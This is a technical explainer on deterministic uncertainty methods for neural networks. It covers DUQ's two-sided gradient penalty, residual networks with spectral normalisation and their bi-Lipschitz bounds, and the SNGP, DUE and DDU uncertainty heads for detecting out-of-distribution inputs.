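The problem is that the penalty controls only how steep the function is in its steepest direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and to a first approximation, a single number computed from it doesn't change along the 3,071 directions perpendicular to the number's gradient.

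Inputs can also collapse along the steepest direction. The function |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, yet it maps −5 and 5 to the same value. Neural networks often use activation functions with such kinks, so they can map distant inputs to the same point while keeping a slope of the right size almost everywhere.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own argument for the penalty "speculative", because the penalty has no effect on directions perpendicular to the gradient, and they say that collapse still seems mathematically possible. They justify the penalty by the fact that it works in their experiments. Later descriptions tend to omit this caveat. For example, Gillis and Trappenberg, in their 2026 review, describe the penalty as "enforcing sensitivity".

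Smoothness isn't guaranteed either, because DUQ penalises the gradient of the summed kernel values rather than the gradient of the representation. A kernel is flat at its centroid, so a small movement of the representation there barely changes the kernel value. The representation can therefore change sharply with the input at such a point without increasing G. Changes in the kernel values can also cancel in the sum, as when a change to the input lowers the value for "cat" by 0.2 and raises the value for "dog" by 0.2.

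The flat top also puts the penalty in conflict with the classification loss. The loss is lowest when a training image sits exactly on its centroid, but there the gradient of its kernel value is zero and the two-sided penalty is λ. With σ = 0.1, an image with a kernel value of 0.99 can have a gradient length of 1 if its projection's average distance from the centroid changes by 0.7 per unit of change in the input. As the image gets closer to its centroid, that distance has to change faster to keep the gradient length at 1.

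No network could meet the target of a gradient of length 1 at every input. Each kernel value is at most 1, so with ten classes the sum is at most 10. If the gradient had length 1 everywhere, following it uphill would raise the sum by 1 for every unit of distance, and the sum would eventually exceed 10. Training, however, applies the penalty only at the training inputs.

The target of 1 is also arbitrary, because it depends on the units of the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues scale the training images so that each colour channel has a standard deviation of 1. A step of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, then changes each number by about 0.018 standard deviations. If the gradient's length stayed at 1, a step of that size in the steepest direction would take the sum from 1 to 0, or from complete certainty to complete uncertainty. That is a very steep slope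 to target with a penalty that is also meant to keep the network smooth.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried two penalties that would seem more direct, one on the gradients of f(x) itself and one on those of the separate kernel values. Exact gradients require a lot of computation because there are so many outputs, so they estimated the gradients from random combinations of the outputs. This worked inconsistently on two moons and gave poor results on larger data sets. They conclude that the sum of the kernel values isn't obviously the best thing to penalise but is preferable to the noisier alternatives. Even with exact gradients, a penalty that controlled only their overall size wouldn't have been enough, because the map from (x1, x2) to (x1, 0) has gradients of the right overall size and still discards x2.

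### What happens on two moons

The main evidence for preferring a two-sided penalty to a one-sided one comes from the two moons dataset. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small network, with three layers of 20 units, on 1,000 points. Without a penalty, DUQ's certainty was high even very far from the data. A one-sided penalty with λ = 1 didn't help, and in both cases regions of high certainty extended out from the crescents. A two-sided penalty of the same weight produced the result described earlier, with certainty only on the crescents.

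We would expect this pattern if penalizing short gradients matters, since a limit on steepness alone permits collapse. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the two-sided penalty also penalizes long gradients much more heavily, with a penalty of 9 instead of 3 at a gradient length of 2. A fairer one-sided version would also square the excess.

The comparison also uses only pictures, with no numerical score, and the researchers rescaled the colours within each figure, so the same shade can represent different levels of certainty in different figures. Two dimensions are also an easy case, because the gradient covers one of the two independent directions in the plane, compared with one of 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

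### What happens on images

On CIFAR-10, the two-sided penalty made DUQ much better at detecting OOD inputs. Increasing λ from 0 to 0.5 raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers from SVHN. This means the chance that DUQ ranks a random house number as more familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image fell by almost half, from 13.9% to 7.3%. However, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, which is about 17% more errors.

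A plain softmax network with the same architecture had an AUROC of 0.906, so DUQ without the penalty, at 0.861, was worse than the model it was meant to improve on. Compared with softmax, DUQ with the penalty gained 0.021 in AUROC and lost about one percentage point of accuracy, a much less impressive result than the jump from 0.861 suggests.

Ensembles scored slightly higher than DUQ. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.933 with five members, 0.941 with ten and 0.942 with fifteen. DUQ's AUROC of 0.927 is close to the five-member result, given its standard deviation of 0.013 over repeated runs.

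On FashionMNIST, the benefit of the penalty was small and depended on the unfamiliar data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested seven values of λ, with five runs each, against two unfamiliar sets, the digits of MNIST and the letters of NotMNIST:

| λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
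| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

Against MNIST, the AUROC peaked at λ = 0.05, returned to its unpenalised value at 0.1, and was lower from 0.2 onwards. The gain at the peak was 0.007, equal to the standard deviation over the five runs. Against NotMNIST, every penalised model scored above the unpenalised one, including those that did worse against MNIST. From λ = 0.2 onwards, accuracy and MNIST detection were both slightly worse than without the penalty, so a stronger penalty does not always trade accuracy for better detection.

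The researchers chose λ = 0.05 based on its NotMNIST score, and noted that the best value for NotMNIST was also the best for MNIST. But λ = 0.5 had the same NotMNIST score to three decimal places and the lowest MNIST score in the table. On CIFAR-10, they chose λ without OOD data.

The source of DUQ's advantage also differs between the two data sets. Against MNIST, a softmax network scored 0.843 and DUQ without the penalty scored 0.948, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new head and loss. Against SVHN, DUQ without the penalty did worse than softmax, so the entire improvement came from the penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the photographs within a CIFAR-10 class vary so much that training more strongly favors collapsing them onto the centroid. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their image results also compare only the two-sided penalty with no penalty,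 so they don't show whether a one-sided penalty would have done as well.

### Cost, and trouble with many classes

The penalty makes training take almost four times as long (103 seconds per epoch instead of 27). Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with the weights. With the penalty, each step first computes how the kernel values change with the input, and then how that gradient changes with the weights. The 75 epochs of the CIFAR-10 experiment therefore take a little over two hours instead of 34 minutes. Prediction needs no extra computation, because the penalty applies only during training.

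Scaling DUQ to more classes has proved difficult. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50 failed to produce a model of reasonable quality. The researchers blamed the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation. After careful tuning, they could train the whole model, but they still found other DUMs more stable.

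Liu and colleagues (2022) report that the two-sided penalty can destabilise the training of deep residual networks and restrict them too much on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100. They also considered DUQ's head hard to scale to many classes, so they tested the penalty with a Gaussian process head. On CIFAR-100, this model had 79.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.777 against SVHN, compared with 80.3% and 0.835 without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty itself causes some of these problems, not just DUQ's class-specific matrices. Even on FashionMNIST, Postels and colleagues found that the best penalty weight for a small fully connected network was zero.

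A later paper, *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, keeps DUQ's head but replaces the penalty with a feature extractor that is bi-Lipschitz by construction. The original method is still used as a baseline, and Hofman and colleagues include it in their 2026 library with λ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the values used in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Input gradients and related quantities also have other uses in OOD detection. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), for example, uses gradients at prediction time, rather than penalising them during training, to find and suppress the features behind spurious confidence.

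Van Amersfoort and colleagues themselves dropped the penalty in 2021, when they introduced DUE. They described the penalty as easy to implement but "only a soft constraint", whose effect and stability depend on its weight in the loss. DUE instead combines residual connections with spectral normalisation, which they found faster and more effective at reducing feature collapse.

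## How do residual connections and spectral normalisation limit distortion?

Residual connections and spectral normalisation limit distortion by making each block of a network add only a small correction to its input. The residual connection, or skip connection, carries the input past the block's layers and adds it to their output. Spectral normalisation caps how strongly those layers can respond to a change in the input. Under strict conditions, the two together guarantee sensitivity and smoothness, but the networks in published DUMs don't meet those conditions.

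### The bounds for one block

A residual block computes

f(x) = x + g(x)

where g usually consists of two or three layers. Let α be the Lipschitz constant of g, which is the smallest number for which ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ α‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs. If α is 0.3 and two inputs are 10 apart, their corrections differ by at most 3.

The difference between two outputs of the block is

f(x) − f(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

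By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the two lengths, and at least their difference. The first part has length ‖x − x′‖ and the second has length at most α‖x − x′‖. If α is below 1, it follows that

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

When α is 0.3, inputs that are 10 apart therefore have outputs between 7 and 13 apart. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) used this argument to build residual networks whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs.

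Neither bound can be improved, because the residual block x + g(x) multiplies every distance by exactly 1 − α when g(x) = −αx and by exactly 1 + α when g(x) = αx. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in an appendix to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, give the lower factor as 1/(1 + α), which must be a slip. For α = 0.9 that would be 0.53, but g(x) = −0.9x gives a factor of 0.1.

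The lower bound depends on the skip connection. Without it, the block would compute only g(x), and spectral normalisation would give only smoothness, because capping the Lipschitz constant of g limits how much distances can stretch but not how much they can shrink. Ten plain layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, reduce every distance to at most 0.35 of its original size and may reduce it to zero.

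The skip connection isn't enough by itself either. If g(x) = −x, the correction cancels the input and the block outputs zero for everything.

### Many blocks in a row

Each block starts from the distances that the previous one left, so the factors multiply. For n blocks with the same α,

(1 − α)^n · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^n · ‖x − x′‖

where f is now the whole stack. Liu and colleagues cite this result as the justification for SNGP. Their version also allows α = 1, but the lower bound is then zero and doesn't prevent collapse.

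Ten blocks give these guarantees:

| α | Lower factor | Upper factor | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

With α = 0.1, the guarantee is useful because if a bird is 20 away from the nearest training dog, their representations are at least 7 apart. With α = 0.9, they could be two billionths apart, which no uncertainty head could distinguish from an exact match in practice, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

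These are worst cases. A network reaches the lower bound only if every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. The theorem allows this, but a trained network may not behave this way.

### Capping a layer

Keeping α small requires limiting how much the layers inside g stretch the differences between inputs. A layer computes Wx + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a constant vector. The constant cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the layer stretches a difference by at most the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. This factor is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm.

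Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increase distances, so the Lipschitz constant of g is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. If g has two layers, each with a spectral norm of at most 0.9, then α is at most 0.81.

Spectral normalisation estimates the norm of each layer during training and compares the estimate σ with the cap c:

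W ← (c/σ) · W if σ is greater than c

W ← W otherwise

If W has singular values 2 and 0.5 and c is 0.9, the rule multiplies the whole matrix by 0.45, so the singular values become 0.9 and 0.225. The weak direction shrinks by the same factor as the strong one, even though it was already below the cap. Layers with a norm below c stay as they are, because the rule sets an upper bound on the norm but no lower bound.

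The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. The CIFAR models of Behrmann and colleagues have 54 residual blocks, with three convolutional layers in each g. With c = 0.9, α is at most 0.9³, or 0.73, and the lower factor for 54 blocks is about 2 × 10⁻³¹. With c = 0.5, α is at most 0.125, and the lower and upper factors are 0.0007 and 578. Any lower factor above zero was enough for their purpose, because it makes the network invertible, but a DUM needs much more than invertibility.

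### Estimating the spectral norm

Computing the singular values of every layer exactly after each training step would take too long, so researchers use power iteration. *Robust learning with implicit residual networks* (2019) writes out the procedure:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Take the length of Wv as the current estimate.
3. Replace v with WᵀWv, rescaled to length 1, and return to step 2.

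Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v soon points mostly along the direction that W stretches the most. Software doesn't need to store Wᵀ, because it can compute WᵀWv as half the gradient of ‖Wv‖² with respect to v.

The estimate is never too high, because W can't stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, but it can be much too low at first. For a matrix with one singular value of 3 and ninety-nine of 1, and a starting vector with equal components along all hundred singular directions, the first three estimates are 1.04, 2.14 and 2.98. If training used the first estimate with a cap of c = 0.9, it would multiply the matrix by 0.87 and leave a norm of 2.6, nearly three times the cap.

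Training usually runs only one iteration per step. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) describes how each step starts from the vector that the previous step ended with. Because the weights change little between steps, the iterations accumulate over training. The estimate should then follow the true norm fairly closely, except when the weights change quickly.

Behrmann and colleagues point out that the cap is still not guaranteed, because the estimate tends to be too low. With c = 0.9, an estimate more than 10% too low leaves a layer with a norm above 1. They therefore checked their trained networks with an exact method and report that g had a Lipschitz constant below 1 in every case. Using few iterations caused no visible harm there, but the check covers only their networks, so anyone using a method that needs the guarantee should repeat it.

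In principle, spectral normalisation adds little computation per iteration, since each layer processes only one extra array rather than a whole extra batch. The measured slowdown varies a lot. In the invertible networks, a forward and backward pass for 128 images took 0.5 seconds with normalisation and 0.2 without. DUE, which also adds a Gaussian process head, took 107 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 103 for an ordinary network.

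### The kernel is not the whole convolution

A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. The layer's matrix W maps the entire input image to the output image, so even for a single-channel image of 32 by 32 pixels, W has about a million entries, most of them zero.

For kernels larger than 1×1, the norm of the convolution differs from the norm of the kernel reshaped into a matrix with one row per output channel, so capping the matrix norm as a shortcut does not put the same cap on the convolution. For example, a 3×3 kernel with one channel and nine weights of 1/3 has norm 1 when reshaped into a row of nine numbers. But on a uniformly grey image, each output away from the edges is the sum of nine equal pixels divided by 3, which is three times the original brightness, so the convolution's norm is close to 3.

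The spectral norm of a convolution can differ from that of its reshaped kernel because neighbouring kernel positions overlap. With a 3×3 kernel, for example, each pixel contributes to nine outputs. For a k×k kernel, the convolution's norm can be up to k times the reshaped kernel's norm, so a 3×3 layer whose reshaped kernel is capped at 0.9 could still stretch some differences between inputs by a factor of up to 2.7. The two norms are equal for a 1×1 kernel, which has no overlap.

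Behrmann and colleagues avoid the problem by running power iteration on the convolution itself. They apply the layer to an image-sized array and then apply its transpose, without writing out W. DUE and DDU also use this method for kernels larger than 1×1, but use an exact algorithm for 1×1 kernels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that power iteration gives a lower bound on the norm, so any remaining error again lets layers exceed the cap.

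### Where real networks break the conditions

Even a perfect estimate of every norm wouldn't make the theorem apply to an ordinary image classifier.

A block can add x to g(x) only if both have the same number of coordinates, so the theorem assumes that the dimension never changes. DUE's Wide ResNet reduces the dimension from 3,072 to 640, so some distinct inputs must share a representation. Smith and colleagues prove this using a 1911 theorem of Brouwer's and conclude that no such network can be bi-Lipschitz for any constants. They don't consider the observation mathematically new, but they say that earlier work on DUMs had overlooked it.

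They also describe how to find inputs that collapse. Near any image, at least 2,432 of the 3,072 independent directions leave the 640 representation values unchanged to a first approximation. One takes a tiny step in such a direction, recomputes the directions and steps again. If the steps don't double back, taking twice as many steps of half the size covers about the same distance in the input but halves the change in the representation. With small enough steps, one can reach a distant image with almost the same representation.

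The proof doesn't rule out a map that preserves distances only between realistic images, if those images occupy a thin enough set. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that a map can approximately preserve distances even when it greatly reduces the dimension, but the residual-block theorem doesn't show that a classifier does so.

Image classifiers downsample several times, reducing the width and height of their feature maps. At these steps the skip connection can't carry x unchanged, so the block computes h(x) + g(x), where h shrinks the feature map. The lower bound then depends on how much h preserves of the difference between two inputs, and it may preserve none.

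In a standard ResNet, the skip connection h is a 1×1 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, so it reads only the top-left pixel of each 2×2 patch. Mukhoti and colleagues replaced it with average pooling, which is more sensitive because it depends on all four pixels. But it still can't distinguish a patch with 1s on one diagonal and 0s on the other from its mirror image, since both have the same average. They also used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. The pixel shuffle in *Structure preserving deep learning* makes downsampling fully reversible by moving the pixels into extra channels, but it doesn't reduce the dimension.

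Most ResNets contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each channel's mean, divide by its standard deviation and multiply by a learned scale. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1, the layer stretches differences in that channel tenfold. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these stretch factors in 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalisation. The factors reached about 12, and 95% of them were above 1. A convolution capped at 0.9 followed by a layer with a factor of 12 can stretch differences by a factor of up to 10.8.

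According to the same paper, SNGP applied spectral normalisation only to the convolutions. DUE extends it to batch normalisation by reducing the learned scales where necessary, so the upper bound holds for the whole network.

**Caps above 1.** The theorem requires α below 1, and the main methods use larger caps on each layer:

| Method | Cap c | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Tuned for each task | Performance on validation data |
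| DUE | 3 | Lowest value without a significant loss of accuracy |
| DDU | 3 | Cross-validation, in the Dirty-MNIST experiment |

Smith and colleagues report that earlier work, including SNGP, typically set the cap c between 3 and 6. The theorem covers none of these settings. With c = 3 and two layers in g, α can be as large as 9. The lower factor 1 − α is then −8, so the lower bound restricts nothing, because distances are never negative. The upper factor for ten blocks is 10¹⁰. The layers of a trained network may have smaller norms than the cap allows, but training doesn't ensure this.

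Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that downsampling isn't bi-Lipschitz and that DUE's uncertainty isn't guaranteed to be correct. Mukhoti and colleagues, however, cite the analysis by Smith's group to support the claim that spectral normalisation leads to the bi-Lipschitz condition. That claim is overstated, since Smith's group proves that the condition can't hold in networks that reduce the dimension.

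### Why not use a tighter cap?

A tighter cap improves the guarantee but leaves the network less able to learn. When α is close to zero, g adds nearly the same vector to every input, so the block is close to the identity map plus a constant shift.

A classifier has to change the relative positions of its inputs. Suppose two pictures of dogs are 10 apart in pixel distance, and a picture of a cat is 1 away from one of them. To bring the two dog pictures closer together than the cat picture and its neighbouring dog picture, the network must change the ratio of these distances by a factor of more than 10. Ten blocks with α = 0.1 can change it by a factor of at most 7.4, so they can't do this. The output layer would have to separate the classes from images still arranged much as they were in pixel space.

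Caps that satisfy the theorem reduce accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-100, the networks of Behrmann and colleagues had an error rate of 24.0% without a cap, 24.6% with c = 0.9 and 29.5% with c = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Smith and colleagues report 94.5% accuracy with c = 0.9 and 95.8% with c = 3. A cap of 3 reduces accuracy little or not at all, which explains why researchers settled on values that the theorem doesn't cover.

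### Do the low frequencies survive?

The representations seem to keep familiar and unfamiliar images apart even though the theorem doesn't apply. Smith and colleagues suggest this may be because residual networks preserve distances between the coarse contents of images, even though they lose some of the detail.

Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies making up the broad shapes and shading and high frequencies making up fine texture and noise. A common downsampling layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer followed by decimation, which keeps every second pixel in each direction. Decimation turns the rows 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both into 1, 1, so a high-frequency wave becomes indistinguishable from a constant. But waves below half the highest frequency survive if a blur first removes the higher ones. After two such reductions, the lowest quarter of the frequency range remains.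 Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so the remaining waves may be enough to tell them apart.

The argument also needs the residual blocks to preserve the low-frequency difference between two images until it reaches the downsampling layer. A convolution multiplies each wave by its own factor and doesn't mix different frequencies. A ReLU does mix them, because setting some pixels to zero amounts to multiplying the image by a mask. The paper claims that this mixing can't increase the low-frequency difference if the low band contains more of the total difference than any other band of the same width. If g also has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, the triangle inequality then gives

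(1 − α)‖low(x) − low(x′)‖ ≤ ‖low(f(x)) − low(f(x′))‖

where low() keeps only the low frequencies.

As stated, this result is false, and a row of four values is enough to show it. Let x = (2, 2, 2, −1.8) and x′ = (1, 1, 1, −0.9), and let the low-frequency part be the average, which is all that remains after blurring and downsampling by a factor of four. The difference is (1, 1, 1, −0.9), and its average component is larger than any of its other wave components (2.1 against 1.9 in the discrete Fourier transform), so the condition holds. Now let g(x) = −0.7 · ReLU(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.7. The block outputs are

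f(x) = (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, −1.8)

f(x′) = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.9)

The inputs had averages of 1.05 and 0.525, but both outputs have an average of 0. The full distance fell only from 1.95 to 1.04, as the ordinary residual bound permits, but all of the remaining difference is at higher frequencies, so downsampling would erase it. The proof wrongly adds up the sizes of the waves as if they never cancelled each other.

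The case for the low-frequency explanation therefore rests on the experiments. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared pairs of images from the same data set. For each block, they counted how often g reduced the low-frequency difference between the two images, which is enough to stop the block from erasing that difference. With caps below 1, g reduced it for every pair, in every block and on all three data sets. The paper's condition on the low band held much less often, for 86% of FashionMNIST inputs and only 18% of cases after the first block, so it can't be why g always reduced the difference.

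Results were mixed with larger caps. On MNIST with c = 6, the first block passed for only 55% of pairs, though the later blocks almost always passed. Networks with large caps tended to fail early in training and improve as it continued, and the researchers have no theoretical explanation for this.

On CIFAR-10, every pair passed in every block, even without spectral normalisation. This result favours residual networks but does little to explain what spectral normalisation adds. The test is also lenient, because a pair passes even if g reduces the low-frequency difference by only 0.1%, in which case the guaranteed lower factor for that block is only 0.001. Pairs from one data set also don't show whether the network keeps unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones, which is what a DUM needs.

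The researchers also searched directly for different images with nearly the same representation. Their algorithm starts from a CIFAR-10 image and takes small random steps, removing the part of each step that would change the distance in representation space. With c = 0.9, it moved images by about 4.5 in pixel distance, while the representation moved by 0.90 for high-frequency changes and 0.63 for low-frequency ones. The low-frequency changes should have moved the representation more if the network preserved low frequencies.

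With a low-pass filter after every residual block, the search no longer found low-frequency changes that barely affected the representation. However, the filters greatly reduced accuracy, and the DUMs in use don't include them.

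## How is uncertainty read from the representation?

SNGP and DUE compute uncertainty by applying a Gaussian process to the representation, while DDU estimates the density of the training data around an input's representation. All three use a residual network with spectral normalisation as their feature extractor, so they differ mainly in the uncertainty head. On image benchmarks, the choice of head seems to matter more than the spectral normalisation.

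### The Gaussian process in SNGP

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that the function's values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, in which nearby points have similar values. In SNGP the points are representations and the values are logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The correlation between the logits at two representations h and h′ falls with distance in the same way as DUQ's kernel values:

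k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

Training data narrow down the possible functions, and each new input ends up with a mean and a variance for its logit. Liu and colleagues turn these into probabilities by shrinking the logits as the variance grows:

p = softmax(mean / √(1 + λ · variance))

where λ is usually π/8, or about 0.39. Dividing every logit by the same number makes a prediction less confident but never changes which class comes first.

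Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has one training example, and we know that its logit for "dog" is exactly 5. At a distance d from that example, the mean is 5k and the variance is 1 − k²:

| Distance d | Mean | Variance | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 3.03 | 0.63 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.512 |

Far from the data, the mean returns to 0 and the variance reaches its maximum, so the classifier gives each class a probability of about 0.5. Liu and colleagues recommend this uniform prediction for unfamiliar inputs, based on a worst-case argument.

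Most of the drop in this example comes from the mean. If the logit had stayed at 5, a variance of 1 would have lowered the probability only from 0.993 to 0.986, and even a variance of 100 only to 0.69. The maximum variance depends on a setting called the kernel amplitude. Liu and colleagues tune it on held-out data, because a large network overfits its training data, which would make the variance look too small. They found that the amplitude affects calibration but has little effect on OOD detection, since rescaling all the variances barely changes how inputs rank.

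### Making the Gaussian process fast enough

An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per training example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of images. SNGP avoids the matrix with random Fourier features. It draws a matrix W of normally distributed numbers and a vector b of random angles, keeps both fixed, and computes

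φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

where D, the number of features, is 1,024 in the image experiments. The product φ(h)·φ(h′) is then close to k(h, h′). The reason is that multiplying two cosines with the same random angle and averaging over that angle leaves a cosine of the difference h − h′, and averaging this over normally distributed weights gives exactly the kernel. With 1,024 features the approximation is typically off by about 0.03 for distant points, whose true similarity is 0.

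The logit becomes φ(h)·β, where β is a vector of learned weights. SNGP's output layer is therefore a linear layer on top of fixed random cosines, and it trains by gradient descent like the rest of the network.

The variance measures how much freedom the training data leave in β. SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, which treats β as normally distributed around its trained value. With two classes, the covariance matrix C and the variance of an input's logit are

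C⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

variance(x) = φ(x)ᵀ C φ(x)

where I is the identity matrix, φ_i contains the features of training example i and p_i is its predicted probability. SNGP can add up the sum in the last pass over the training data.

If 1,000 training examples share the representation of a new input and each has p = 0.9, the variance at that input is 1/(1 + 1,000 × 0.09), or 0.011. An input whose representation is unlike any of theirs keeps a variance of about 1. But if the network gives each of the same examples p = 0.999, the variance at the first input is 0.50, because examples classified with near certainty constrain β only weakly. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the variance may separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs less sharply than the table above suggests.

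SNGP takes little compute to run. Liu and colleagues (2020) reported 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten.

When Liu and colleagues compared the random features with an exact Gaussian process on a one-dimensional regression problem, the two behaved similarly, but the random features added ripples away from the data because cosines don't decay. van Amersfoort and colleagues raise a more serious objection in their 2021 paper on DUE. With enough data, a model with a fixed number of weights has little uncertainty left about any of them, so its variance shrinks even where there are no data. When they trained SNGP on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle, its uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 points, but with a million points it was as narrow as on the data.

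### Inducing points in DUE

DUE keeps the original kernel and summarises the training set instead. It places a small number of inducing points in the representation space and learns their positions and a distribution over the function's values there. The prediction for a new input combines these values, with weights that depend on the input's similarity to the inducing points. An exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to n³ for n training examples, while one with m inducing points takes time proportional to m²n. For the 50,000 training examples in CIFAR-10, n³ is 125 trillion, while m²n is 5 million with ten inducing points.

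An input far from every inducing point has a similarity of nearly 0 to all of them, so its variance returns to the starting value regardless of the number of training examples. In the experiment with the gap, DUE's uncertainty was similar with 1,000 and a million points. DUE's mean returns to a learned constant for each class, so its prediction far from the data is uniform only if these constants are equal.

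On CIFAR-10, using more than ten inducing points did not significantly change DUE's accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues initialise these points at the centres of clusters in the representations and adjust them during training. With about as many inducing points as classes, DUE is rather like DUQ with its centroids, although DUE learns its inducing points with a different loss and also provides a variance.

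A Gaussian process also works for regression, which DUQ's one-versus-rest loss doesn't allow. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE on data from a health programme for infants. To estimate how much a treatment would help each infant, the model predicts the outcome with and without it, and the Gaussian process gives the uncertainty of the difference. Passing the 10% most uncertain cases to an expert left an error of 0.48 on the rest, compared with 0.91 after passing on a random 10%. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 0.76 and 1.14. The data set has only about 750 infants, but the researchers repeated the test over 1,000 splits.

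### What goes wrong in deep kernel learning

DUE is a form of deep kernel learning, so its training objective includes the determinant penalty described earlier, which rewards moving features together. The other part of the objective rewards fitting the labels, which presumably keeps different examples apart.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, show why this may not be enough. For regression with n examples and labels y, write the covariance matrix, including noise, as sK, where s is a learned overall scale. Apart from a constant, the objective is

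−yᵀK⁻¹y / (2s) − ½ log |sK|

where the first term measures fit and the second penalises complexity. For any fixed K, the best scale is s = yᵀK⁻¹y / n. Substituting this into the first term gives −n/2, whatever features the network has learned. At the optimum, the fit term therefore can't favour one feature extractor over another, and only the complexity penalty distinguishes them. The labels still have some influence because s depends on them. But the penalty rewards correlation between any two training examples, even if their labels differ.

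Ober and colleagues found that deep kernel learning could overfit worse than a network trained without a Gaussian process. Training on small random batches reduced the problem, and averaging over many settings of the network's weights largely fixed it. A DUM can't use this averaging because its weights are fixed by definition.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use this argument to explain feature collapse, and restrict the extractor instead. The algebra applies to regression but not exactly to classifiers, whose labels aren't normally distributed.

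GPDNN, a deep kernel method from 2017, reduced the representation to 25 numbers before applying the Gaussian process. This made unfamiliar inputs harder to distinguish from the training data, because they had fewer directions in which to differ. DUE uses all 640 numbers from its Wide ResNet and doesn't need GPDNN's separate pre-training phase.

### Fitting a density after training in DDU

DDU leaves the classifier's softmax layer and training loss alone. Once training is over, Mukhoti and colleagues run the training set through the network once and compute the mean μ_c and covariance matrix S_c of each class's representations. Each class then has its own normal distribution, and the density at a representation z is

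q(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, S_c)

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c.

Because of the covariance matrix, the density falls faster in some directions than in others. Suppose the dogs' representations have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Moving a distance of 1 from their mean lowers the log density by 0.125 in the first direction, where that distance is half a standard deviation, and by 50 in the second, where it is ten. Earlier work fitted normal distributions to a trained network's features using a single covariance matrix for all classes. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues report that using a separate matrix for each class detects OOD inputs better.

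Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data and memory. A Wide ResNet's representation has 640 numbers, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. The representations of 500 images vary in at most 499 independent directions, so the estimated covariance matrix can't be inverted without a correction, such as adding a small constant to its diagonal. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 dimensions, so the matrices contain about 4 billion numbers, over a hundred times as many as the network has weights. Liu and colleagues call methods of this kind computationally prohibitive at that scale, although Mukhoti and colleagues did run DDU on ImageNet.

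### Why one score can't do both jobs

Mukhoti and colleagues use Dirty-MNIST to demonstrate why DDU needs both density and softmax entropy, with pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar inputs. For a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, the pattern was as follows:

| Input | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digit | Low | High |
| Ambiguous digit | High | High |
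| Clothing | Low, high or in between | Low |

Neither column distinguishes all three kinds of input. Entropy confuses clothing with digits, and density confuses clean digits with ambiguous ones.

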